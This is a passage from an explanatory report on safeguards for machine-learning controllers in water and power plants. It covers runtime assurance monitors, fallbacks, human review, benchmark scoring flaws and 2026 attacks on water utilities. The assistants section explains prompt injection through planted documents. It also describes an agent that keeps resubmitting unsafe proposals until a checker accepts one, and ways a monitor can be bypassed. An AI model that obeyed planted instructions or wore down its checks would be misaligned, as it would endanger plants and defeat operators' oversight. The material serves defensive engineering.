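The PLC can enforce the first layer by clamping, which Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) describe in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. If the limit is 80% of full speed and the model outputs 95%, the pump runs at 80%. Engineers can also make commands expire, so that a delayed one doesn't take effect after conditions have changed. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned control in robots and similar machines, describes this method. But simple clamping ignores the state of the plant, so a pump running at a permitted 60% will still overfill the reservoir if it runs all night.

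A safety shutdown system has its own sensor, logic and way of cutting power. *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, by Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, presents separating safety from control as a way to keep software manageable. A system whose only job is to stop a pump has few possible states, so engineers can test it far more thoroughly than they can test a controller that also saves electricity.

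No command or software update can override an overflow pipe or a spring-loaded relief valve. However, mechanical protection works only against physical extremes such as too much water or pressure. It can't correct a chlorine dose that is 6% too low, and an overflow pipe doesn't help when a reservoir runs dry.

### The Simplex design

Runtime assurance is a design in which a simple, trusted controller takes over when a complex one nears an unsafe state. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008) summarises the aim as keeping the safety of the simple algorithm while gaining the features of the complex one.

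Sha (2008) illustrates the idea in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with the example of sorting a list. The computer has a fast sorting program that nobody can prove correct and a slow one that has been proven correct. It runs the fast program, prevents it from altering any items, and checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the computer uses the slow program instead, so the final list is correct whatever mistakes the fast program makes.

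With physical equipment, there is often no quick way to tell whether a command is the best one. Sha's solution is to check something easier, namely whether the plant would still be in a state that the trusted controller can handle. The design works as follows:

1. The complex controller, such as a neural network, proposes a command.
2. A monitor uses the latest readings to work out where the command could take the plant.
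3. If the trusted controller could still keep the plant safe from there, the command goes ahead.
4. If not, the switching rule gives control to the trusted controller.

The trusted controller can be much less efficient than the complex one, because it is meant to be predictable. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a new, complex normal flight controller and a secondary controller that uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions the secondary one can manage.

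Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify. Faults in the complex software must not corrupt the trusted controller or the switching software, the trusted controller must run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the design allows for. A plant that ran both controllers on one server without isolating them could fail on the first two. For example, if the model used up all the memory, the trusted controller might stop as well.

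### Leaving enough time to recover

A plant can be within its limits and already beyond rescue. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to act while the trusted controller can still succeed. For a car, this means

vT + v² / (2a) ≤ d,

where v is the speed, T is the delay before the brakes work, a is the deceleration and d is the distance to the wall. At 25 metres, a car that can slow by 8 metres per second every second could stop from 72 kilometres an hour if there were no delay. A delay of half a second reduces that to 59.

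The reservoir needs a similar margin. Suppose it overflows at 5.00 metres and the pumps can raise the level by at most 1 centimetre a minute. The monitor checks the level once a minute, the switch to the trusted controller takes up to two minutes, and the pumps take three minutes to stop. The level sensor may read up to 2 centimetres too low. The highest safe switching level is

5.00 − 0.02 − 0.01 × (1 + 2 + 3) = 4.92 metres.

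*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the same basic technique, in which engineers calculate a margin from the fastest possible change and the time between checks. They use the pumps' maximum rate, even when the pumps are running slowly, because the learned controller could speed them up just after a check.

The next table shows what happens if one condition changes and nobody updates the switching level.

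| Change | Switching level needed | Highest level if the rule stays at 4.92 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.92 m | 5.00 m |
| A new pump doubles the fill rate | 4.86 m | 5.06 m |
| The monitor checks every 10 minutes | 4.83 m | 5.09 m |
| The sensor may read 10 cm too low | 4.84 m | 5.08 m |
| A person takes 15 minutes to approve the switch | 4.77 m | 5.13 m |

Above 5.00 metres, the excess water goes down the overflow pipe.

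The trusted controller here could be an old rule that starts the pumps at 3.0 metres and stops them at 4.5. It can't leave the pumps off permanently, because the town keeps using water. If demand lowers the level by 0.4 metres an hour, the reservoir falls from 4.92 to 3.0 metres in less than five hours, and the pumps must then restart. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies the same reasoning to cars by checking whether a command leaves the car able to both avoid a crash and finish its journey.

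### Handing back control

If control returned to the model as soon as the reading fell below 4.92 metres, the model might restart the pumps within minutes and trigger another takeover. Repeated switching can wear out equipment. Hobbs and colleagues describe a latched design, in which the trusted controller stays in charge until a separate condition holds. At the reservoir, this condition could require the level to fall below 4.5 metres, which would happen about an hour later, and an operator to confirm that the cause is understood.

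Unnecessary takeovers are also a problem, because they may lead people to disable the protection. Auto GCAS, a runtime assurance system on F-16 fighter jets, rolls the aircraft level and pulls it up if it is about to hit the ground. Here, the pilot takes the place of the complex controller. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and began a recovery when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers chose to have the system act less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, by which time an alert pilot would already have pulled up. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

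Takeovers can also hide a model's degradation. If the model gets worse and the trusted controller takes over more often, the reservoir never overflows, so nobody complains. Auto GCAS records data on every activation, and a plant could similarly track the number of takeovers for early warning that the model is getting worse.

### What the guarantee assumes

The most important assumption is that the monitor receives true measurements. If the reading stays at 4.0 metres while the reservoir fills, no switching level will help. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that a safety filter can fail along with the planning software if both use the same corrupted inputs. The monitor therefore needs an independent sensor.

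Even true readings may not be enough if they leave out something important. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove a limit that applies to any monitor. Suppose a full reservoir with a frozen sensor and a half-full one with a working sensor produce identical readings. Filling is dangerous in the first case and useful in the second. Because the monitor can't distinguish the two cases, one that allows filling in at most 5% of the dangerous cases can allow it in at most 5% of the useful ones. A stricter monitor would block nearly all useful work, so the operator needs another measurement.

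The guarantee also depends on the plant matching the engineers' description of it, as the new pump in the table shows. The pumps must respond to the trusted controller, and the model must have no way to control them without going through the monitor. If an engineer connects the model directly to a pump for a test and forgets to remove the connection, the model can bypass the monitor.

Auto GCAS checks itself for missing component signals and for values outside a reasonable range, and it won't start a recovery if a system it depends on has failed. Staying off suits an aircraft with an alert pilot, because a faulty system could fly the aircraft into the ground. If the monitor fails at a reservoir where nobody is on duty, it may be safer to stop the pumps and call someone out.

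### From fixed rules to learned controllers

A neural network works well as the complex controller because the safety argument doesn't depend on understanding how the network works. Engineers can retrain or replace the network without repeating the proof, as long as the monitor, the trusted controller and the plant stay the same.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adapts the design for neural networks. In the traditional version, the trusted controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. The new version retrains the network when it proposes a potentially unsafe action, and can later return control to the network. The paper applies this to a ground rover and an artificial pancreas. Retraining during operation can still teach a network to accept bad data, so the protection still depends on the monitor.

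It can be difficult to prove in advance that a trusted controller is safe for a complicated system. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replaced that proof with checks during operation. They proved that modelled groups of F-16s would not collide, even though the neural networks flying them sometimes produced unsafe commands. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) explains that such designs check a whole sequence of commands and use a stored safe sequence if the check runs out of time. This gives the complex controller more freedom, but the calculations may be too slow for small embedded computers. A fixed switching level may be the only practical choice on an old PLC.

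### Falling back to older automation or manual control

The easiest fallback for many plants is the automation they had before the model. The old rules are already in the PLC, and staff know how they behave. But they can go out of date if nobody uses them. If a utility has since connected a housing estate and added a second pump, a rule from ten years ago may fill the reservoir too slowly in summer or stop the pumps too late. Engineers can test the old rules by running the plant on them for a day every few months.

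Manual operation is harder because someone has to read local gauges, operate valves and pass on information by phone or radio, in shifts, at every site that matters. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 696 practitioners by SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation. Only 15% said their critical processes could run safely in manual mode for more than 48 hours. Another 34% said they were partly capable, and 40% did not know.

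The question was about losing the central control system, which is much worse than losing one model. If a forecasting model fails, the operators' screens and the PLCs still work. The 15% is more relevant to an attack that leaves staff unable to trust the network carrying their readings, and 48 hours may then be too short. Almost 20% of incidents in the 2025 SANS survey took more than a month to remediate, according to Hoffman, though plants would not necessarily run by hand for all that time.

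Industrial security leaders were much more confident than the practitioners. All who answered expected their plants to keep running if an attacker took over the office network. Of these, 62% expected to use manual controls temporarily, and 38% expected to run indefinitely with the plant's systems cut off from the rest. The sample of leaders was smaller, and they answered a different question, so the two results are not directly comparable. The security consultant John Strand said in The IT Nerd (2026) that some old systems can't be isolated without causing serious operational problems, which is a reason to doubt plans to run in isolation.

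Practice seems to be the weak point. In an earlier SANS survey, 56% of organisations had a documented plan for reduced or manual operation and had exercised it. The 2026 leaders said that office IT security staff must attend 83% of their discussion-based exercises, but that plant managers and front-line operators, who would run the plant by hand, must attend only 58%. Organisations that test their plans every year and include control systems in their wider recovery planning were more likely to expect to restore their most critical site within a day (46%, against 27% of all respondents). These are self-assessments, and organisations that test regularly may also have more money and staff.

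### Human review and over-reliance

Many operators count on a person to catch a model's mistakes, but checking every recommendation can take most of a shift and rarely turn up an error. Suppose a model makes 200 recommendations in a shift and one in 1,000 is wrong. The reviewer will see a wrong one about once every five shifts. If a proper check takes two minutes, checking all 200 takes nearly seven hours. A reviewer with other work to do will soon start approving recommendations without checking them.

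Hobbs and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, write that people initially assume machines are perfect and lose trust quickly after errors. An operator may therefore trust a new model too much at first, then ignore it after it makes errors, even if it is usually right. Pilots' trust in Auto GCAS grew when they could turn it off, when its manoeuvre matched their own training, and when they knew it was 98% reliable. These findings explain why pilots accept a protective system, but they don't measure how often a control-room operator would follow bad advice or how quickly manual skills fade.

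In the 2026 SANS survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response to an incident or create severe operational risk, an indirect sign of how much plants depend on individual skill. Those veterans may have learned to run the plant before it had much automation. Their successors will need deliberate practice, because they will rarely have to take over from a reliable model.

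A plant could test how well operators catch the model's mistakes by adding wrong recommendations in a simulator or a training session. If operators catch 12 out of 20, human review misses about 40% of them, and managers can decide what other protection they need. Asking operators to write down their own estimate before seeing the model's would also keep them in practice and show how often the two differ.

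### Language-model assistants and agents

The language models that Californian utilities use, described earlier, only search, summarise and match documents, and a person decides what to do. Software agents use a language model to choose actions and also carry them out through other programs. Researchers are already testing such agents on other infrastructure. In *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026), agents adjust a mobile phone network, and a separate program called an arbiter settles conflicts between them. The researchers estimate that an agent's response takes effect about seven seconds after a change in the network. They therefore require at least eight seconds between adjustments, so that agents don't react to conditions that their last adjustment has already altered.

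Such an agent is too slow for a grid protection device that must act in milliseconds. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) points out that making a decision, checking it and carrying it out must all fit within one control cycle. In a one-second cycle, if the model takes 600 milliseconds and the command takes 200 to arrive, 200 remain for the safety check. Agents are better suited to slow decisions, such as planning tomorrow's maintenance.

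A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it is working on as text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. An attacker may therefore be able to change what the model does by putting instructions in an email, a supplier's manual or an outage report, which is called prompt injection. If the model reads documents from outside, the attacker needs no access to the control network.

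The harm a misleading document can do depends on the assistant's authority. If the assistant can only read, the document might lead it to leave an important outage out of a summary, but if it can also send commands, it might change a set point. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) notes that systems built on large general-purpose models typically lack a verified fallback and a formal rule for when to switch to it, both of which runtime assurance needs.

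Read-only access is therefore a strong protection. An assistant that works on exported copies of plant data, with no connection back to the controllers, can't open a valve, no matter what it reads. The allied cybersecurity agencies also favour such one-way arrangements. The assistant could still reveal confidential data. It could also mislead an operator, so staff need access to the original records.

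A person should approve each change an assistant proposes before it takes effect. The approver needs to see the exact command and independent readings, because any text that misled the assistant may also have shaped its explanation. Repeated requests weaken such checks. Wan and colleagues calculate that if a checker wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe proposals and its errors are independent, an agent that keeps submitting different unsafe proposals has a 40% chance of getting one through in ten attempts, and 92% in fifty. They propose that the checker first work out the full set of safe commands, then reject anything outside it, however many times the agent tries. A plant could also limit the number of attempts and call an engineer after the second refusal.

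### The case for faster automated action

Requiring human approval everywhere is dangerous when the person may be unable to respond. In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times, but it was the aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) that levelled it and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. If the system had needed the pilot's approval, he would have crashed.

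Supporters of automated defence similarly argue that if a cyberattack can spread within minutes, a defence that has to wait for a meeting is of little use. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, warns that attackers use AI to find weaknesses faster than traditional defences can respond. Its 18 recommendations include measures to support AI-enabled defences in plants and to improve resilience.

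*Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids* (Tackett, Francis and colleagues, 2025) examines attacks that make a grid's voltages swing more and more widely until outages spread. An operator can sometimes stop this by load shedding, which means cutting off some customers. Speed matters, but the wrong cuts do harm. In a simulated grid with 14 buses, cutting off the same customers stopped one attack and worsened another. The researchers trained a neural network on ten seconds of readings to predict which cuts would help.

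The network classified 92% of 2,561 test cases correctly, although always answering "this cut won't help" would have been right in 77%. The researchers set it to be cautious, so it was right 95% of the time when it predicted that a cut would work, but it missed 32% of the cuts that would have worked. A 5% risk of making things worse may be acceptable if the alternative is a blackout, but it is much less acceptable if the alarm that started the process was false, because customers would lose power for nothing. The tests did not use a real grid, and Tackett and colleagues leave the final choice to an operator or another algorithm.

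Auto GCAS is a stronger precedent for simple automation than for learned control, because it carries out one manoeuvre that engineers tested in advance, when doing nothing would almost certainly be fatal. Plants can similarly let trusted software move equipment to a known safe state without approval, but require a person's approval to leave that state. At the reservoir, the pumps would stop immediately and restart under the old rule, but a person would decide when the learned controller could resume. A power grid is harder to protect this way, because cutting off a hospital can endanger patients, while keeping it connected may help bring down the rest of the grid. Engineers and public authorities must therefore agree in advance which customers an automatic system may disconnect.

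## What do laboratory tests and recorded incidents show about real plants?

Most of the evidence for these detectors and safeguards comes from recordings, simulations and small testbeds. Published scores are often higher than the same detector would get in a working plant, because of how researchers divide and score their data. Real attackers have also behaved differently from those in the experiments. In the best-known incidents, they targeted the equipment and its controllers and did not need to mislead a model.

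### Ten years of the same recordings

Researchers still test new detectors on the SWaT recordings of December 2015. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports F1 scores of 0.93 to 0.98 on them for five kinds of neural network. The eleven detectors that Ozbek and colleagues trained on clean SWaT data scored 0.73 to 0.88. Studies differ in how they prepare, divide and score the data, so the higher scores don't show that the first five are better.

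They can also differ in which sensors they use. *Position: Quo Vadis, Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection?* (2024) notes that several recent methods used only some of the sensors in SWaT and WADI, without saying which ones or why. Leaving out sensors can be reasonable if others can leave out the same ones. *Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022), for example, names the three signals it excluded from the two datasets.

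Forty-one attacks on one small plant are also a small sample. If a detector catches 33 of them, or 80%, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 90%, even if the attacks were a random sample of those a plant might face. They were not random, because one team chose and launched them all. Researchers have also tested against these same attacks for ten years, and have probably favoured designs that happen to do well on them.

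### Test data that the model has almost seen

Researchers normally keep some data out of training and test the model on it. If they pick the test readings at random from a continuous recording, a tank level from 12:00:01 may go into the test while the levels from 12:00:00 and 12:00:02 go into training. With 80% of the readings in the training set, about 96% of the test readings have at least one immediate neighbour there. The model can then score well by memorising nearly identical readings, which won't help with next month's readings.

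In a 2026 benchmark subtitled "Evaluation Choices Can Decide the Outcome", Islam and Shihavuddin measured this effect on recordings from a power-system testbed. The data come in 15 files, and neighbouring rows within a file are often almost identical. The researchers kept the model type and settings the same and changed only how they divided the data.

| | Rows divided at random | Whole files kept for testing |
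|---|---|---|
| Test rows with a near-copy in the training data | 45.8% | 5.0% |
| Average of the F1 scores for attacks and other events | 0.905 | 0.594 |
| The same score for random guessing | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Most of the loss came from false alarms, as the detector labelled most harmless events in unfamiliar files as attacks. Five earlier studies of these recordings reported scores of 0.89 to 0.94, but all five took training and test rows from the same files. The dataset has 78,368 rows, but Islam and Shihavuddin argue that a claim about new recordings rests on a sample of 15, the number of files.

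The effect of a random division depends on the data. Data from the researchers' two simulated grids contain no near-copies, and keeping whole days for testing lowered the scores by only 0.009 and 0.026. An operator buying a detector could ask the vendor for results from a later period or a different site, where near-copies are unlikely.

Poor data preparation can also make detectors look worse than they are. In data from a laboratory gas pipeline, the injected false pressures were so extreme that the usual scaling turned every ordinary pressure into nearly the same number. When the researchers changed the scaling and retuned the models, the scores of six of the eight detectors rose by 0.17 to 0.20.

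### Full credit for a single hit

In point-adjusted scoring, a detector that raises an alarm at any moment during an attack gets credit for every moment of it. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives a small example in which the same predictions score 0.32 without the adjustment and 0.85 with it.

In a hypothetical recording of 100,000 seconds that contains 20 attacks of 600 seconds each, even a useless detector that flags 1% of the seconds at random would get credit for detecting almost every attack. The chance that it flags none of an attack's 600 seconds is 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.2%.

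| | Scored second by second | With point adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Attack seconds counted as caught | 120 of 12,000 | About 11,970 of 12,000 |
| Normal seconds flagged | 880 | 880 |
| F1 score | 0.02 | 0.96 |

According to Lyu's *Did We Actually Fix It?* (2026), point adjustment was the default for years, until Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that random scores could earn a nearly perfect F1 with it. Fung and colleagues re-evaluated detectors for industrial systems the same year. They also concluded that the usual point-by-point F1 score was a poor guide to practical use, and recommended scores based on whole stretches of time. *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (2023) reports that random scores reach a point-adjusted F1 of 0.907 on readings from a Mars rover mission.

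*Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* uses point adjustment because plant staff care whether the detector caught the event, and the number of alarms during the event hardly matters. That reasoning is sensible, but it better supports counting attacks instead of seconds and reporting false alarms separately. Counted this way, the random detector catches all 20 attacks but also flags 880 normal seconds in 28 hours, which is too many false alarms for a control room. An alarm in the last minute of an attack may also come after the tank has overflowed, so the 2023 paper proposes giving less credit for later detection.

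Lyu tested several replacements for point adjustment on six public benchmarks, which did not include SWaT. With one attempt, a random detector rarely did well on any of the new scores. Even on affiliation-F1, the most lenient, it came within 10% of the best real detector on at most 11% of the recordings. That share rose to a quarter when Lyu kept the best of three random attempts, and to 98% with the best of 41. Repeated attempts had much less effect on scores based on precision and recall.

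Researchers often try many settings and publish the best result, so readers need to know how many they tried. Plant operators get only one attempt, because they have to choose the settings before an attack happens.

### Attackers with too much or too little knowledge

The results of tests against deliberate attackers depend heavily on what the researchers let the attacker know. On the testbed recordings, one of Islam and Shihavuddin's quantum detectors scored 0.56 before any attack, 0.52 against false data prepared on another model, and 0.01 against an attacker with full knowledge. Reporting only the second test would make the detector look robust, but few plants are likely to face the attacker in the third.

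Some of these tests gave the attacker access that would be hard to obtain. In one set, the attacker could try about 600 inputs for each record, which an outsider could rarely do in a control room. The researchers also altered summary values that combine 128 measurements, so a single change could affect all of them. Some of those measurements are on/off signals from protective relays, which cannot change by a fraction. Islam and Shihavuddin therefore describe this access as an upper limit on what a real attacker would have.

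A worst-case test is still useful for comparing defences, because a defence that works against a stronger attacker should also work against a weaker one. But it can't show how often an attack would succeed in practice, because that requires a test on a finished product.

### Traffic signs and commercial cars

The clearest comparison between laboratory and product comes from cars. Many cars have a camera system that recognises traffic signs and displays them to the driver. Researchers had shown that stickers on a sign could stop vision models from recognising it, but mostly on academic models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested three published attack methods on four cars from top-selling brands in the United States. The assumed attacker knew nothing about the cars' software and designed the stickers using publicly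 available models.

The team drove each car past stop signs or 25-mile-an-hour signs, depending on which its system could recognise, and repeated every test three times. The team counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Combinations of method, public model, car and sign | 30 |
| Combinations that never worked | 28 |
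| Combinations that worked all three times | 2 |
| Overall success rate on the cars | 6.67% |
| Average success rate in the original papers, on models the attacker did not know | 51.6% |

Both successes involved stop signs and the same car. One used a method that had worked less than 20% of the time in its original paper, so laboratory results can also underestimate the danger to a particular product. The researchers reported the weakness to the manufacturer.

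Part of the difference seems to arise because three of the four cars kept a recognised sign in memory until they passed its position, even if it had been out of sight for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, the stickers must work at every moment when the car could recognise it. If they work 90% of the time and the car has 20 independent chances to recognise the sign, it stays hidden in only 12% of cases (0.9²⁰). When Wang and colleagues took this memory into account, the success rate of some attack methods fell from between 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

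The same memory makes a car more vulnerable to false signs. If a car accepts a fake sign only 10% of the time, it has an 88% chance of accepting it at least once in 20 chances, and it will then remember the sign. Memory can't explain all the failed attacks, because the car without it also recognised its stop sign in every test.

These were small tests in good conditions. The team drove at 5 miles an hour on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, which gave the cars plenty of time to recognise a sign. Three runs are also few, since an attack that worked half the time would fail all three one time in eight. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least a third of such systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, while the team tested one model from each of four.

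For a plant, this means a model's error rate is different from the failure rate of the product that contains it. None of the power grid and water plant studies described so far includes a similar comparison of commercial detectors. Until someone publishes one, operators have to test the whole product at their own site.

### Stuxnet and the Ukrainian grid

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, interfered with the programmable logic controllers (PLCs) that ran centrifuges. It replayed old readings so that operators' screens looked normal while the centrifuges ran at damaging speeds. Zhou and colleagues cite the attack in *SRLR* as a reason to check controllers' commands.

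If an anomaly detector had relied on the readings that Stuxnet replaced with old recordings, it would probably have raised no alarm. An attack on the process can therefore defeat a machine learning model even if the attacker does not know it exists. A vibration sensor with a separate connection would have had a better chance of revealing the damage.

In December 2015, intruders in the networks of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies opened circuit breakers remotely and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews restored power within hours because they could still operate equipment by hand. A year later, malware opened breakers at a transmission substation near Kyiv, and part of the city lost power for about an hour. The attackers had no reason to manipulate a forecast or evade a detector, because they could already send commands to the breakers.

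### The 2026 attacks on American water systems

A much larger set of incidents began to emerge in 2026. In April, several American agencies warned that hackers linked to Iran were breaking into industrial equipment. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said the reported effects included wiped configurations, disrupted operator screens and software-based tampering with sensors. In July, a wave of intrusions affected water utilities, including more than 30 community systems in Minnesota.

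CISA (2026) warned on 30 July that intruders were locking operators out of PLCs that utilities had left exposed to the internet by changing the PLCs' passwords. The intruders also disconnected some PLCs by changing their network addresses. Some utilities had to run equipment by hand for long periods or tell customers to boil their water. Even well-protected utilities were at risk, because suppliers and integrators had sometimes installed cellular modems that appeared in no records.

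By 4 August, ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026) reported possible intrusions in a dozen states but no widespread disruption to water supply or treatment. *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, describes pressure loss and flooding at some sites but says officials had found no evidence that drinking water had become unsafe.

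Counts of the victims vary. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Warns Water Utilities*, reports over 100 exposed systems for July, while Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reported in October that there were hundreds of water systems in at least 12 states. Both say that many of the devices should never have been on the internet, had default passwords or no passwords, and shared a network with unrelated equipment.

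Most worryingly, Paganini reports that in some cases the intruders disabled alarms and shutdown processes without the operators receiving any notice. This removes some of the protection meant to limit the harm from a faulty model or pump. In December, *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) reported a new campaign against water and energy companies in the United States and Britain. According to the security company Palo Alto Networks, the group responsible, CyberAv3ngers, had moved from defacing monitoring computers to sabotaging computers used for safety. An overflow pipe, or a float switch wired directly to a pump's power supply, would still work after such an attack.

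In August, officials suspected Iran of the July attacks but had not formally blamed it. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks* (2026) reports that officials had expected Iranian cyberattacks to continue despite a preliminary agreement in June.

### Why the record contains no attacks on models

None of these accounts of Stuxnet, the Ukrainian outages or the water attacks describes a confirmed attack on a machine-learning component. The closest is the sensor tampering in the EPA's list, which could have fed false readings to a model if one was in use, but the EPA doesn't mention one. A few well-known incidents can't prove that no such attack has happened, and MITRE's "realized" labels don't show whether one has happened at a plant because they aren't specific to plants.

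One explanation is that attackers have easier options. Someone who can change the password on a PLC doesn't need to study a detector, and many small water systems may not have one. Misleading a plant's model usually requires access to the plant's network or sensors, and an intruder with that access may be able to do damage more directly. The water attacks support this explanation. The intruders made their presence obvious by locking operators out, so they had little reason to hide from an anomaly detector.

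Stuxnet's creators, by contrast, needed the damage to continue for months without anyone understanding the cause. If a plant had a good detector, an attacker with a similar aim would have a strong reason to mislead it.

The other explanation is that such attacks have happened but nobody recognised them. A successful attack would look like a missed fault or a gradual loss of accuracy, and staff might just retrain the model. Many organisations don't know what equipment they have. Greig cites a government audit in which only 7 of 22 US federal civilian agencies had fully met a requirement to list their connected operational technology and similar devices by September 2024. The audit didn't cover utilities, but an organisation that cannot list its controllers is unlikely to have a reliable list of its models.

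The lack of known attacks on models is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because many may go unrecognised or unreported. Suppose five had taken place. If each had a 20% chance of being recognised and made public, the chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.8⁵, or 33%. If each had an 80% chance, it would be only 0.03%. Companies describe poor records and unclear reporting channels, so the true chance of an attack being recognised and made public is probably closer to 20% than to 80%.

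The evidence that simpler routes of attack work is much stronger, because attackers have used them repeatedly. A small utility with a PLC exposed to the internet should therefore fix that before spending money on protecting a model. A large utility that has already closed the easy routes has less reason to be reassured, since its remaining attackers are likely to be more capable and patient.

### AI tools in attackers' hands

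Greig writes that AI has rapidly made sophisticated attacks easier and operational technology a more likely target. In the opinion article *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems*, Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky (2026) also treat advanced AI tools as a threat to weak water systems. Neither source is evidence that the July intruders used AI, and default passwords would have let them in without it.

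AI is likely to matter more for work that used to require time or specialist knowledge. If an attacker needs a day to study each target, studying 100 utilities takes more than three months. If software cuts that to an hour per target, it takes about four days. Attackers may then target small utilities that once didn't seem worth the effort.

Attackers have rarely had both a good understanding of a plant's process and the skill to mislead its detector, but AI could help them with both. Laboratory experiments that assume a knowledgeable attacker may therefore become a better guide to real threats. Defences that depend on physical separation should lose less value than those that depend on attackers' ignorance, because a tool that explains how a detector works doesn't give an attacker access to a sensor on a separate cable.

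Defenders can also use automated tools. According to Paganini, CISA's August guidance recommends that utilities scan their own internet addresses for exposed equipment, and the agency offers a service that does this. A scan can find a forgotten modem before an attacker does, but someone still has to disconnect it.

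## What do governments and standards bodies ask of operators?

Most of what governments ask of operators who use machine learning is voluntary, as is CISA's scanning service. The main exceptions are the security standards for North America's large power systems and, from December 2027, the European Union's AI Act.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

The most detailed advice for plant operators comes from CISA and ASD's ACSC, which published it on 3 December 2025 with seven partner agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They set out four principles: understand the technology and its risks, decide whether the plant needs it, make named people responsible for governing and testing it, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

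To illustrate the decision, the agencies describe a fictional company that wants a model to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Before buying anything, the company decides that the model should cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and that false alarms must be rare. Setting targets in advance makes it easier to drop a model that misses them. But the agencies give no number for missed failures, and the only risk they list is replacing equipment too early, although a generator that fails without warning could cost much more.

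Once a model is in use, the agencies want operators to keep an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them, and to keep timestamped logs of each component's inputs and outputs. The logs should identify the model separately from any person or ordinary machine, so that an investigator can see whether the model or an operator changed a set point. Operators should also define a known good state, or limits for safe behaviour, so that they can tell when to restore a system from a backup.

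To catch drift, the agencies recommend running statistical checks on the model's outputs and comparing the number of false alarms with the number of real events. They also tell operators to keep updating models with new plant data, but data from a faulty meter can make a model worse, as in the earlier example of monthly retraining.

The agencies prefer a push-based connection, in which a computer inside the plant's network sends selected data out to the model and the model has no standing connection back in. Like read-only access for language-model assistants, this keeps an intruder who breaks into the model away from the controllers, but it doesn't suit a model that runs a pump directly. Sending data out also carries a risk, because a pressure reading that would normally soon lose its value to an outsider can leave traces in a model trained on it.

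Operators can put a model's recommendations through the approval process they already use for changes to the plant. If a model controls equipment, the agencies want points at which a person can step in, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. They are firmer about language models, saying these "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they can invent plausible but false information. Operators can still use them to search and summarise documents, as the Californian utilities do.

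Many models come built into equipment that a plant buys, so the agencies suggest contract terms. The vendor should list the software components, explain where its models run and let the operator switch AI features off. It should also tell customers if it finds that a model can give improper advice. Ordinary security notices cover flaws that an intruder could use, but a model can recommend the wrong dose without any such flaw.

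The agencies also ask operators to choose thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual control. They give no figures, since a safe threshold depends on the process. For instance, a waterworks might stop using a model's dosing advice if it differs from the old rule by more than 20% for an hour.

The agencies encourage operators to try tools that explain a model's decisions, but they call it "an open question" whether current techniques would be adequate for plants. An explanation might show that a recommendation depended mainly on a flow meter, but it wouldn't show whether the meter's reading was correct.

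All of this advice is voluntary. BP, Australian infrastructure operators and several security companies contributed to the document. Some of those companies sell monitoring products for plants, so they have a commercial interest in advice to monitor more.

### NIST's unfinished profiles

Operators will have to wait for much of the more detailed American guidance. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, first released in 2023, is general and voluntary, and NIST is now revising it. In *Concept Note*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced a profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure on 7 April 2026, which will adapt the framework to that setting.

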